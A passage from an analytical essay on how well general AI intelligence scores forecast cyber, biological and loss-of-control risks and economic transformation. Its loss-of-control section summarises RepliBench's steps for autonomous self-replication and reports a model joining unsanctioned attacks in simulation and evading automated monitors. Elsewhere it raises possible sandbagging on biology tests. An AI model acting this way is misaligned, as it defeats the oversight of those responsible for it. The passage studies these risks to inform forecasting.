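| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | – | Finished 11 of 11 |
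| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – | Finished 12 of 12 |

Models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 could succeed on the weakly defended network. On the hardened network, the model that scored 7.8% failed and the models with far higher scores succeeded. One explanation is that attacking along a planted route mostly requires knowledge of common weaknesses, which a model can get from training data, whereas attacking a network without such a route requires the model to find out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

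The Astra models' behaviour in the two tests supports this explanation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on Zero Energy they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out the rules of each unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, wrote them in a compact notation of its own and used that notation to plan. These are similar skills, so ARC-AGI-3 may be more useful to forecasters for the hardest attacks than for routine ones.

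Three models from one company are little evidence, though. GPT-6 Astra is newer than Sol and probably better at most tasks, so many other benchmarks would rank the two in the same order. AISI expects to test other developers' models, which would be more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. If ARC-AGI-3 tracks the ability to attack hardened networks, both should do well on Zero Energy.

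Even if the relation holds, ARC-AGI-3 gave no advance warning of Astra's cyber ability. OpenAI first said in August that Astra might reach Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ARC Prize had not yet published any score for the model. A forecaster watching cyber tests would have known of the risk several weeks earlier than one watching ARC-AGI-3.

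### Cyber ability as several skills

Cyber ability also has parts that can improve at different rates. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI separates finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw. An attacker needs both. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

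The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, when some of the organisations had access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models on this work, so the increase could come largely from more searching. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

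A cyber index can therefore hide uneven abilities, just as a general index can. Small models that recognise known flaws might rank low on any general measure and still help a defender, or an attacker who can already develop exploits. For an attacker who can't, the better measure is how well a model carries out a whole attack, so AISI's ranges are more informative about danger than tests of separate skills.

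Over longer periods, cyber skill and broader software skill have improved at similar rates. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time an expert would need, and estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. It warns that its estimate for the longest cyber tasks rests on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend.

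A forecaster could reasonably use the general trend in software skill to estimate roughly when models will manage longer attacks, but the estimate for any one model could be wrong by months. If Epoch's seven-month figure is right, a forecast from the trend would have predicted Mythos Preview's level of exploit development for about November 2026 rather than April.

### Access and safeguards

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, for security work. It does better than Astra on most of OpenAI's cyber tests, including those where Astra does not refuse the task, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The extra training made the model more dangerous in one field, and there is no reason to expect that it raised the model's puzzle score by a comparable amount. OpenAI initially gave the specialised version only to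 selected, approved customers.

The public can use Astra, but with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests to measure what the models could do, not what customers could get from them. A model's ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't depend on whether its safeguards are on, off or broken, or on whether ten approved companies can use it or anyone can download it.

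OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats capability and risk separately. A model's level describes what it can do, and safeguards are supposed to limit how much of that capability an attacker can use. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches the High level only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

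Those protections work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. He expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027. Computing costs would then be a small barrier. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168.

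An attack's success also depends on the target's defences. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks without human help, given the security practices it commonly sees, but it doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

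A forecast of harm therefore needs at least two dates, one for when some model first has the ability and another for when attackers can use it. An intelligence measure can help predict only the first. If the NCSC is right about open models, the gap between the two dates could be only a few months, which would make the first date more useful. The gap would be longer if developers stopped releasing the weights of their most capable models.

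### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. The independent evaluator SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological safety filters disabled. The model scored about 61%, while human experts scored 21.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) excludes questions the model refused to answer, so the 61% measures the model's knowledge, not the help an ordinary user could get.

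The biological danger also depends on uplift, which is what a person can do with a model that they couldn't do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) measured uplift directly in a randomised trial. It assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models or only the internet, on tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

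Good answers might not have helped the novices for several reasons. A test question already contains the relevant details, because an expert chose them. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what went wrong and describe it before the model can give a useful answer. The novice then has to tell good advice from bad and carry it out with little practical experience. The comparison group could also use a search engine, so a model added value only where it was better than one.

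Models had already beaten experts on virology questions when the trial took place. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test in the paper that introduced it, about twice the expert average. If such a score automatically produced uplift, the trial would probably have shown some. Its result is therefore good evidence against treating test scores as a direct measure of danger.

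It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by four-fifths to models nearly tripling it. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

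The result also may not hold for newer models. Scores on the virology questions have risen by about 17 points since o3, and models can now do longer tasks with less direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. This is closer to laboratory work than answering questions, but a simulation doesn't test whether a novice can physically do the procedure. Only another trial could show whether the newer models help novices more than their predecessors did.

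A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can already do the bench work and may need help with only one difficult step. The virology questions may be better evidence about them, because a trained user can supply the details a good answer depends on and judge the reply.

Biology also shows why one general score can't stand in for several kinds of danger. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical risks. SecureBio found no distinct improvement over GPT-6 Astra in biology. The newer model scored about three points higher on the virology questions and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

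### Biological design tools

Some AI systems with no general ability could still contribute to a biological attack. Biological design tools learn from data such as protein sequences and predict or propose new molecules. They can't hold a conversation or play a game, so they would score close to zero on an ability battery and on ARC-AGI-3. They would probably rank as low as Deep Blue on universal intelligence.

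Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes the dangers of biological design tools from those of language models. Language models could help more people use existing knowledge, which would increase the number of potential attackers. Design tools could help people who are already skilled to make pathogens worse than any found in nature. If Sandbrink is right, the danger from design tools could grow even if the general scores of AI systems stayed the same.

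However, a design tool is less independent than a language model that attacks a network, because it needs a user who knows what to ask for, a laboratory, and someone who can make and test its designs. It counts as a false negative only if dangerous capability includes what a skilled person could do with the system. The definition used here includes this, but a forecaster who cares only about what AI can do alone would leave design tools out.

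General models could also make specialised tools easier to obtain. SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards came close to the published tools' performance on some tasks and exceeded it on others. A person without the skill to build a design tool might therefore get one from a model with strong general and programming ability.

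### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The research team included Hendrycks and Khoja, who later worked on the AGI Score. The team reduced models' scores on a range of ordinary benchmarks to one general component, as Epoch did, and calculated how strongly that component correlated with scores on each safety benchmark.

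One of the benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. More capable models tended to score considerably higher on it, so a developer who set out only to improve general capability would normally have made models more knowledgeable about weapons too. This is evidence that general scores can help forecast models' hazardous knowledge, even though they weren't designed to.

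The correlation arises because those models learned from broad collections of text, and a model that absorbed more chemistry would absorb more dangerous chemistry as well. The correlation can break down if a developer treats dangerous subjects differently. The researchers who built the weapons benchmark also presented a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It lowered scores on the benchmark while leaving general performance almost intact.

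The 2026 results suggest that general scores are less closely related to dangerous skills than to dangerous knowledge, and that the relation is weaker for single models than for whole generations, though these results don't repeat the *Safetywashing* analysis. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploit development. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some biology tests and got worse on others. Answering multiple-choice questions about weapons is also very different from carrying out an attack, as the trial with novices showed for virology.

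If a model scored much lower on a dangerous subject than its general ability would suggest, and its developer hadn't removed that knowledge, evaluators would have a reason to test it again, because it might have done badly on purpose. Thezvi worries that this could happen on biology tests, noting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. There is no proof that this has happened.

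### Misuse and loss of control

All the dangers discussed so far involve misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm. In a loss of control, the system itself pursues an aim that the people responsible for it didn't intend, and they can't stop it. The distinction matters for intelligence measures because a human attacker can make up for much of what a model lacks, by choosing the target, paying for the computers, remembering last week's work and starting again after a failure. A system acting against people's wishes has to do most of this itself.

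Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the kind of system that could seek power on a dangerous scale. It has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of how the world works.
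- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its environment.

General measures test planning more directly than they test hacking or virology. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 requires planning, and the AGI Score covers both planning and the long-term memory needed to follow a plan for months. Rising scores are therefore some evidence that models are getting closer to the second property. Neither measure tests strategic awareness, although a model that has read widely about politics and business may have it anyway.

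However, Carlsmith's first property requires superiority only at "some" powerful tasks, not general intelligence. A system could meet it with hacking and engineering skills while lacking a sense of rhythm or the ability to follow a film. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that Self-Sustaining AI could arrive before AGI. A system could therefore have all three properties and still fail a battery of ability tests.

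AISI has tested some of the skills a system would need to survive outside its developer's control. *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication into getting resources, obtaining a copy of the model, installing it on other computers and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups. AISI judged that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself at the time. They could do many of the steps but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

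Those results are old, and later models are far better at long computer tasks. The division into parts is still useful because it shows how a single missing skill could stop the process. Suppose a system meets one unexpected obstacle a week, such as a cancelled account or a software update, and a single failure shuts it down. If it has a 90% chance of overcoming each obstacle, it has about a 6% chance of lasting 26 weeks (0.9^26). At 99%, the chance is about 77%. A human attacker can benefit from one success in ten, but this system needs to succeed nearly every time, at problems that nobody could list in advance. Measures of breadth and adaptability should therefore be more informative about whether a system can keep running than about misuse.

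This argument is weaker if a system can run as many copies. A system running on a hundred computers would survive the loss of one, so it could tolerate more failures. People might also help it, either because they were deceived or because they wanted to. Either kind of help would reduce the general ability the system needs and make loss of control more like misuse.

No intelligence measure covers what a system is inclined to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took part in unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But according to Business Standard, Astra broke its safety rules less often overall than Sol in OpenAI's tests, though it was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade automated monitors under adversarial testing. Astra scored far higher than Sol on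 ARC-AGI-3, but a forecaster could not have inferred from that score whether either kind of misbehaviour would become more common.

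## How a system that fails the tests could transform the economy

One skill may be enough for an attack, but a system as narrow as Deep Blue could hardly cause another industrial revolution. To transform the economy, an AI system that falls short of AGI would have to affect work far beyond the tasks it does well. It could be one of many specialised systems that together cover most jobs. It could automate research, which would lead to new technology in every industry. Or companies could run so many copies of it that people would only have to do the parts of the work it can't do. In each case, the economic effect depends on how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the work.

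### Many specialised services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future of Comprehensive AI Services. Many systems would each do a limited task, such as translating text or designing engines, instead of one machine doing everything. A translation system might contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and history but would use it only to translate.

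The services would include developing new ones. If a client wanted something that no existing system could do, AI development tools would work out what the client meant, then build a system, test it and improve it with users' feedback. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year. A specialised system that costs $5 million to develop pays for itself only if it saves at least 100 years of work. If AI cuts that cost to $5,000, saving about five weeks of work is enough. Cheap development could therefore make a huge number of small tasks worth automating.

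Any one of these services would fail all three intelligence measures, but the whole network might not. Drexler's subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, and a network that could develop a service for any task would count as a general intelligence. If evaluators treated it as one system, it could send each question in an ability battery to the service best at answering it. An incomplete network that does most valuable work but can't develop services for the rest would be a clearer false negative.

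AI development since 2019 has only partly followed Drexler's description. Companies now build many services on a few general models, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Cyber from Astra. But much as he described, developers still do most of a model's training before release, and users mostly get a finished product.

A network of services has difficulty with work that spans several of them. Drexler argues that the tasks in AI research are loosely connected and that none requires competence at everything. This is plausible for designing chips and writing benchmarks, but less so for running a hospital ward, where a nurse might realise that a patient's confusion, new medicine and missed breakfast are related. Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a service. Until someone builds a coordination service that works well enough, people have to coordinate, and the network can't look after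 more patients than they can handle.

### How far partial automation goes

Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If tea becomes 1% cheaper relative to coffee and people respond by drinking 2% more tea relative to coffee, the elasticity is 2. If they drink only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

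Suppose the economy's tasks fall into two equally important halves, and total output is 1. AI then makes one half 100 times as productive and leaves the other unchanged. If the elasticity between the halves is σ (sigma), output becomes

Y = (½ × 100^r + ½ × 1^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Fourati used this same family of means to combine ability scores, with the exponent determining how far a strong ability could make up for a weak one. In this case, the exponent determines how far cheap automated work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

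- At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 100 + ½) = 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2.
- At an elasticity of 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes the geometric mean, so output is √(100 × 1) = 10.
- At an elasticity of 2, r is ½, so output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5², or about 30.

These figures hold the number of workers in each half constant. If AI replaced all the workers in the automated half and they moved to the other half, output there would double.

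| Elasticity | Output if one half is 2 times as productive | Output if it is 100 times as productive | Output if it is 100 times as productive and its workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 33 |

Whether AI is transformative could therefore depend more on the elasticity than on the AI. Over twenty years, a doubling of output would add about 3.5% a year to growth, and a tenfold rise would add about 12%. The larger figure exceeds the 10% world growth that METR's briefing lists as one economic definition of AGI.

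At an elasticity of 0.5, making the automated half of tasks 1,000,000 times as productive instead of 100 times would add only about 1% to output, because the other half would still limit it. Automating more tasks would raise output far more. If AI made 90% of tasks 100 times as productive, output would rise about 9-fold, and at 99% it would rise about 50-fold. A system that is good at nearly all tasks would then raise output more than one that is brilliant at half of them, which is one reason to favour measures that reward breadth.

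In the example, the automated half's share of spending would fall from 50% to about 1% if the elasticity were 0.5, but rise to about 91% if it were 2. Nobody has measured the right elasticity, because nobody knows which tasks AI will leave to people. Economists have often estimated how easily firms substitute machinery for labour in general, but those estimates divide the economy differently. The history of farming suggests a value below 1, since farming's share of the economy shrank as farms became far more productive. This isn't conclusive, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

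At least one study has tried to estimate an elasticity within AI research, measuring how well researchers' labour and computing power for experiments can replace each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's findings as inconclusive and suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. Their answers might not narrow down the elasticity much. In the table, doubling the productivity of one half raises output by 33%, 41% or 46%, depending on the elasticity, and few managers could tell those apart. The gains differ greatly only after a much larger increase in productivity, so modest gains from AI so far are compatible with very different futures.

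The elasticity probably also depends on the kind of task and how long people have to adapt. Steps in the same process tend to be hard to substitute. For example, a restaurant can't make up for a shortage of waiters by cooking more meals. Rival products are easier to substitute, and so are ways of working once firms can redesign them, as when the restaurant eventually lets customers collect their own food. A value below 1 seems the safer assumption for the first years of automation, though it could be higher later.

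### Automating research

Making half the economy more productive raises output once, but research can keep raising it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* therefore focuses on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), his term for one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA could fall short of a full AGI Score, because research doesn't draw on every ability in the battery. But automating "essentially all" of research is a demanding standard. A scientist has to choose a problem, plan long projects, notice odd results and remember which experiments failed months earlier. A system that could do all this would probably do well on much of the ability battery and on ARC-AGI-3, so it would fail the tests only narrowly, unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The more useful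 question for forecasters is what happens when AI automates only part of research.

Karnofsky's definition also leaves open how large the speed-up would be. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve, an AI that designed it instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight. Companies could run more trials at once, but they would still have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

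AI research has fewer delays of this kind because its experiments run on computers. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay on competing definitions, that AI could automate this research before most other jobs, and puts the chance of automated AI research before 2029 at about 25%. AI companies are already trying to automate it, so there is some evidence of their progress.

### What AI companies report

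Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, because a researcher who leaves all the programming to Claude might still spend most of the week deciding what to test and what the results mean.

Anthropic also found that human code review became the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speedup of a whole process when one part gets faster. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-halves example at an elasticity of 0.5. If writing code took half of a project's time and became ten times as fast, the whole project would take 55% as long, or go about 1.8 times as fast.

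Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. It rates work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

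Anthropic based these ratings on internal records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. The gain would be small if Claude led only work that people already did quickly.

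Research speed is closer to what a forecaster needs. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, even though Claude writes a large share of the company's code.

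These claims are hard to check from outside. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and detail of its questions, and noted that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes more generally that the evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

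The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a chart published by OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. At that rate, 250 working days would come to $150,000. Spending doesn't measure output, and some of it may be wasteful. But a company that pays this much presumably expects the tools to be worth it, so spending is stronger evidence than a count of lines of code.

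The models' research skills are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

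Faster research produces a better model, which makes the next round of research faster still. For this loop to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues work out what that would require by following the loop in three steps. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

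1. A model that is one point better increases effective research effort by some percentage. This percentage is the main unknown.
2. More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less computing to train an equally capable model. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency.
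3. Better efficiency raises capability. Each 1% adds about 0.065 points to the index, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

If one point increases research effort by 15%, efficiency also rises by 15%, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about 1 point, so the loop sustains itself. If the increase is smaller, each round adds less than the one before and the extra progress dies away.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers, but Anthropic staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these numbers, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6 of a point, then about a third, and so on, so feedback makes AI progress faster but not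 yet self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold gain is probably too high. With a twofold gain, which is more than Anthropic claimed for its research in August, the result is only about 4% per point. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and one estimate the paper lists is ten times. With that estimate and everything else the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a fourfold gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but a twofold gain would not.

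The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, so the latest improvements may contribute more than 9%. In a lightly reviewed note for METR (2026), two of the group write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

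A self-sustaining loop wouldn't require general intelligence, because the condition for one depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The economy depends on broader capabilities, so AI could make rapid breakthroughs in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at managing people or running a building site. Even that rapid improvement might be brief. If training a model has two necessary stages that use equal computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half, as in the economy with an elasticity of 0.5.

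Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from much less data and keep learning after release. An AI that failed the intelligence measures could thus help build one that passed them. The failing score would be a false negative when the acceleration began, though perhaps only briefly.

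### Many copies, with people filling the gaps

Companies could also use uneven systems in enormous numbers. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, about four times as many as a full-time employee. If it also works at twice human speed, a thousand copies do more hours' worth of work than 8,000 full-time employees.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies would grow from single-digit thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of them AI agents. At least one company has since reached the tens of thousands. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

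That same month, Anthropic said it didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of what they add. Many were probably doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or waiting for limited computing power to run their experiments. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten thousand of them provide less variety of ideas than ten thousand researchers would.

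The less human time it takes to check an unreliable system's work, the more useful it is to run many attempts. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, a system gets it right 30% of the time, and a person needs 12 minutes to check each attempt. The system needs 3.3 attempts on average to get one right, so checking takes 40 minutes and the person saves only 20. If software could reject the bad attempts, the person would check only the good one and save 48 minutes. Many mediocre agents should therefore transform programming, where software can do some of the checking, sooner than work whose quality only an expert can judge.

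In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people still direct the work, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, AI has to take over 99% of it. If people still had to do 5%, the company would need 500 of them. A system could reach 99% and still fail an ability battery if the remaining 1% required an ability the battery tests. But it would have to be reliable across almost everything the company does, and a low AGI Score would be a reason to doubt that reliability.

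### Learning on the job

The best argument that a failing score is informative applies when the system lacks an ability that nearly every job needs. Todd argues that AI with a narrower range of abilities than people will remain a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like adding workers. He lists several abilities that models lacked in early 2026, including managing projects longer than a couple of days and learning from more than about a week of experience. Models have improved since then, but the argument still applies wherever such gaps remain.

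If AI couldn't learn a particular firm's customers, suppliers and habits, almost every job might still include a part only a person could do. Suppose this part takes 20% of working time and nothing can replace it. Once AI does the other 80%, each person can handle the human part of five jobs, and output can rise fivefold. Over twenty years that is growth of more than 8% a year, so even an AI with this limitation could be transformative. But growth from this source then stops, because every further job needs more human time. If AI could also learn on the job, a company could expand its workforce by buying more computers.

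GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would therefore be important to a forecaster, because it shows that the model lacked an ability that could remove this limit. The total score alone wouldn't show this, since a system could lose the same ten points on rhythm, reaction time and other abilities that few jobs need.

Drexler replies that competence and learning are separable. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly, and AI systems can work without learning because a separate process trains them. A developer can use the combined experience of a million self-driving cars to improve their software, then send the update to all of them.

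This works well for knowledge that many users need, such as how to handle a kind of junction that a million cars encounter. It works less well for knowledge that only one firm needs, such as the fact that its biggest customer dislikes phone calls. The firm may not want to share that with a developer, and a few examples may be too little to train on. Drexler's expert would have the same trouble. Colleagues could bring her one hard problem after another, but someone else would have to remember what she had tried and decide what to ask next.

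Written notes and databases can do some of this for an AI system by recording facts, such as a customer's dislike of phone calls. To do all of it, they would also have to capture skills that experienced workers find hard to write down, such as a plumber's feel for when a pipe's thread is about to strip.

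## High scores and the economic effects so far

GPT-6 Astra essentially matched human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with one of its two harnesses, so it came close to passing an intelligence measure. If the economy hardly changes as a result, Astra will be a false positive. A high score affects the economy only if the system can do whole jobs reliably at a cost employers accept. Firms then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it, and the extra output has to be large enough to measure. There is some evidence on each step, although much of it predates Astra.

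### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can finish paid freelance work. Its 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

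An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading the work against detailed checklists, but found a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards.

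When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of its freelance projects. Scale Labs' public RLI leaderboard gives GPT-5 a score of 1.67%, or four projects out of 240, although the same model had an AGI Score of 57% on the ability battery.

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Import AI (2026) reported. That figure covered only 218 of the projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or about 38 projects, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12% to 21% for a sample of this size. Claude Opus 4.8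 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. There appear to be no published scores for Astra or the later Fable models.

Some of the increase probably came from better test conditions. Early agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. Newer agents had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software when it scored about 4%, so those changes alone can't explain a score of 15.8%.

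The failures were often basic. In Scale Labs' analysis of earlier agents, 46% of failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, and some were both. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the model.

The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge in place of people. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with the 6.3% people had accepted, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. A forecaster could therefore use automated marking to follow relative progress, but not to estimate how much work AI can already do.

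Project length doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do the work either. On software tasks, models usually fail more often the longer the task would take a person, but this pattern doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecast that AI will manage week-long software tasks by some date therefore can't simply be extended to other remote work.

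### GDPval and APEX-Agents

AI systems score much higher on two other benchmarks of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and Mercor's APEX-Agents covers three highly paid professions. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both with the RLI.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
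|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts devised them | Experts devised them |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
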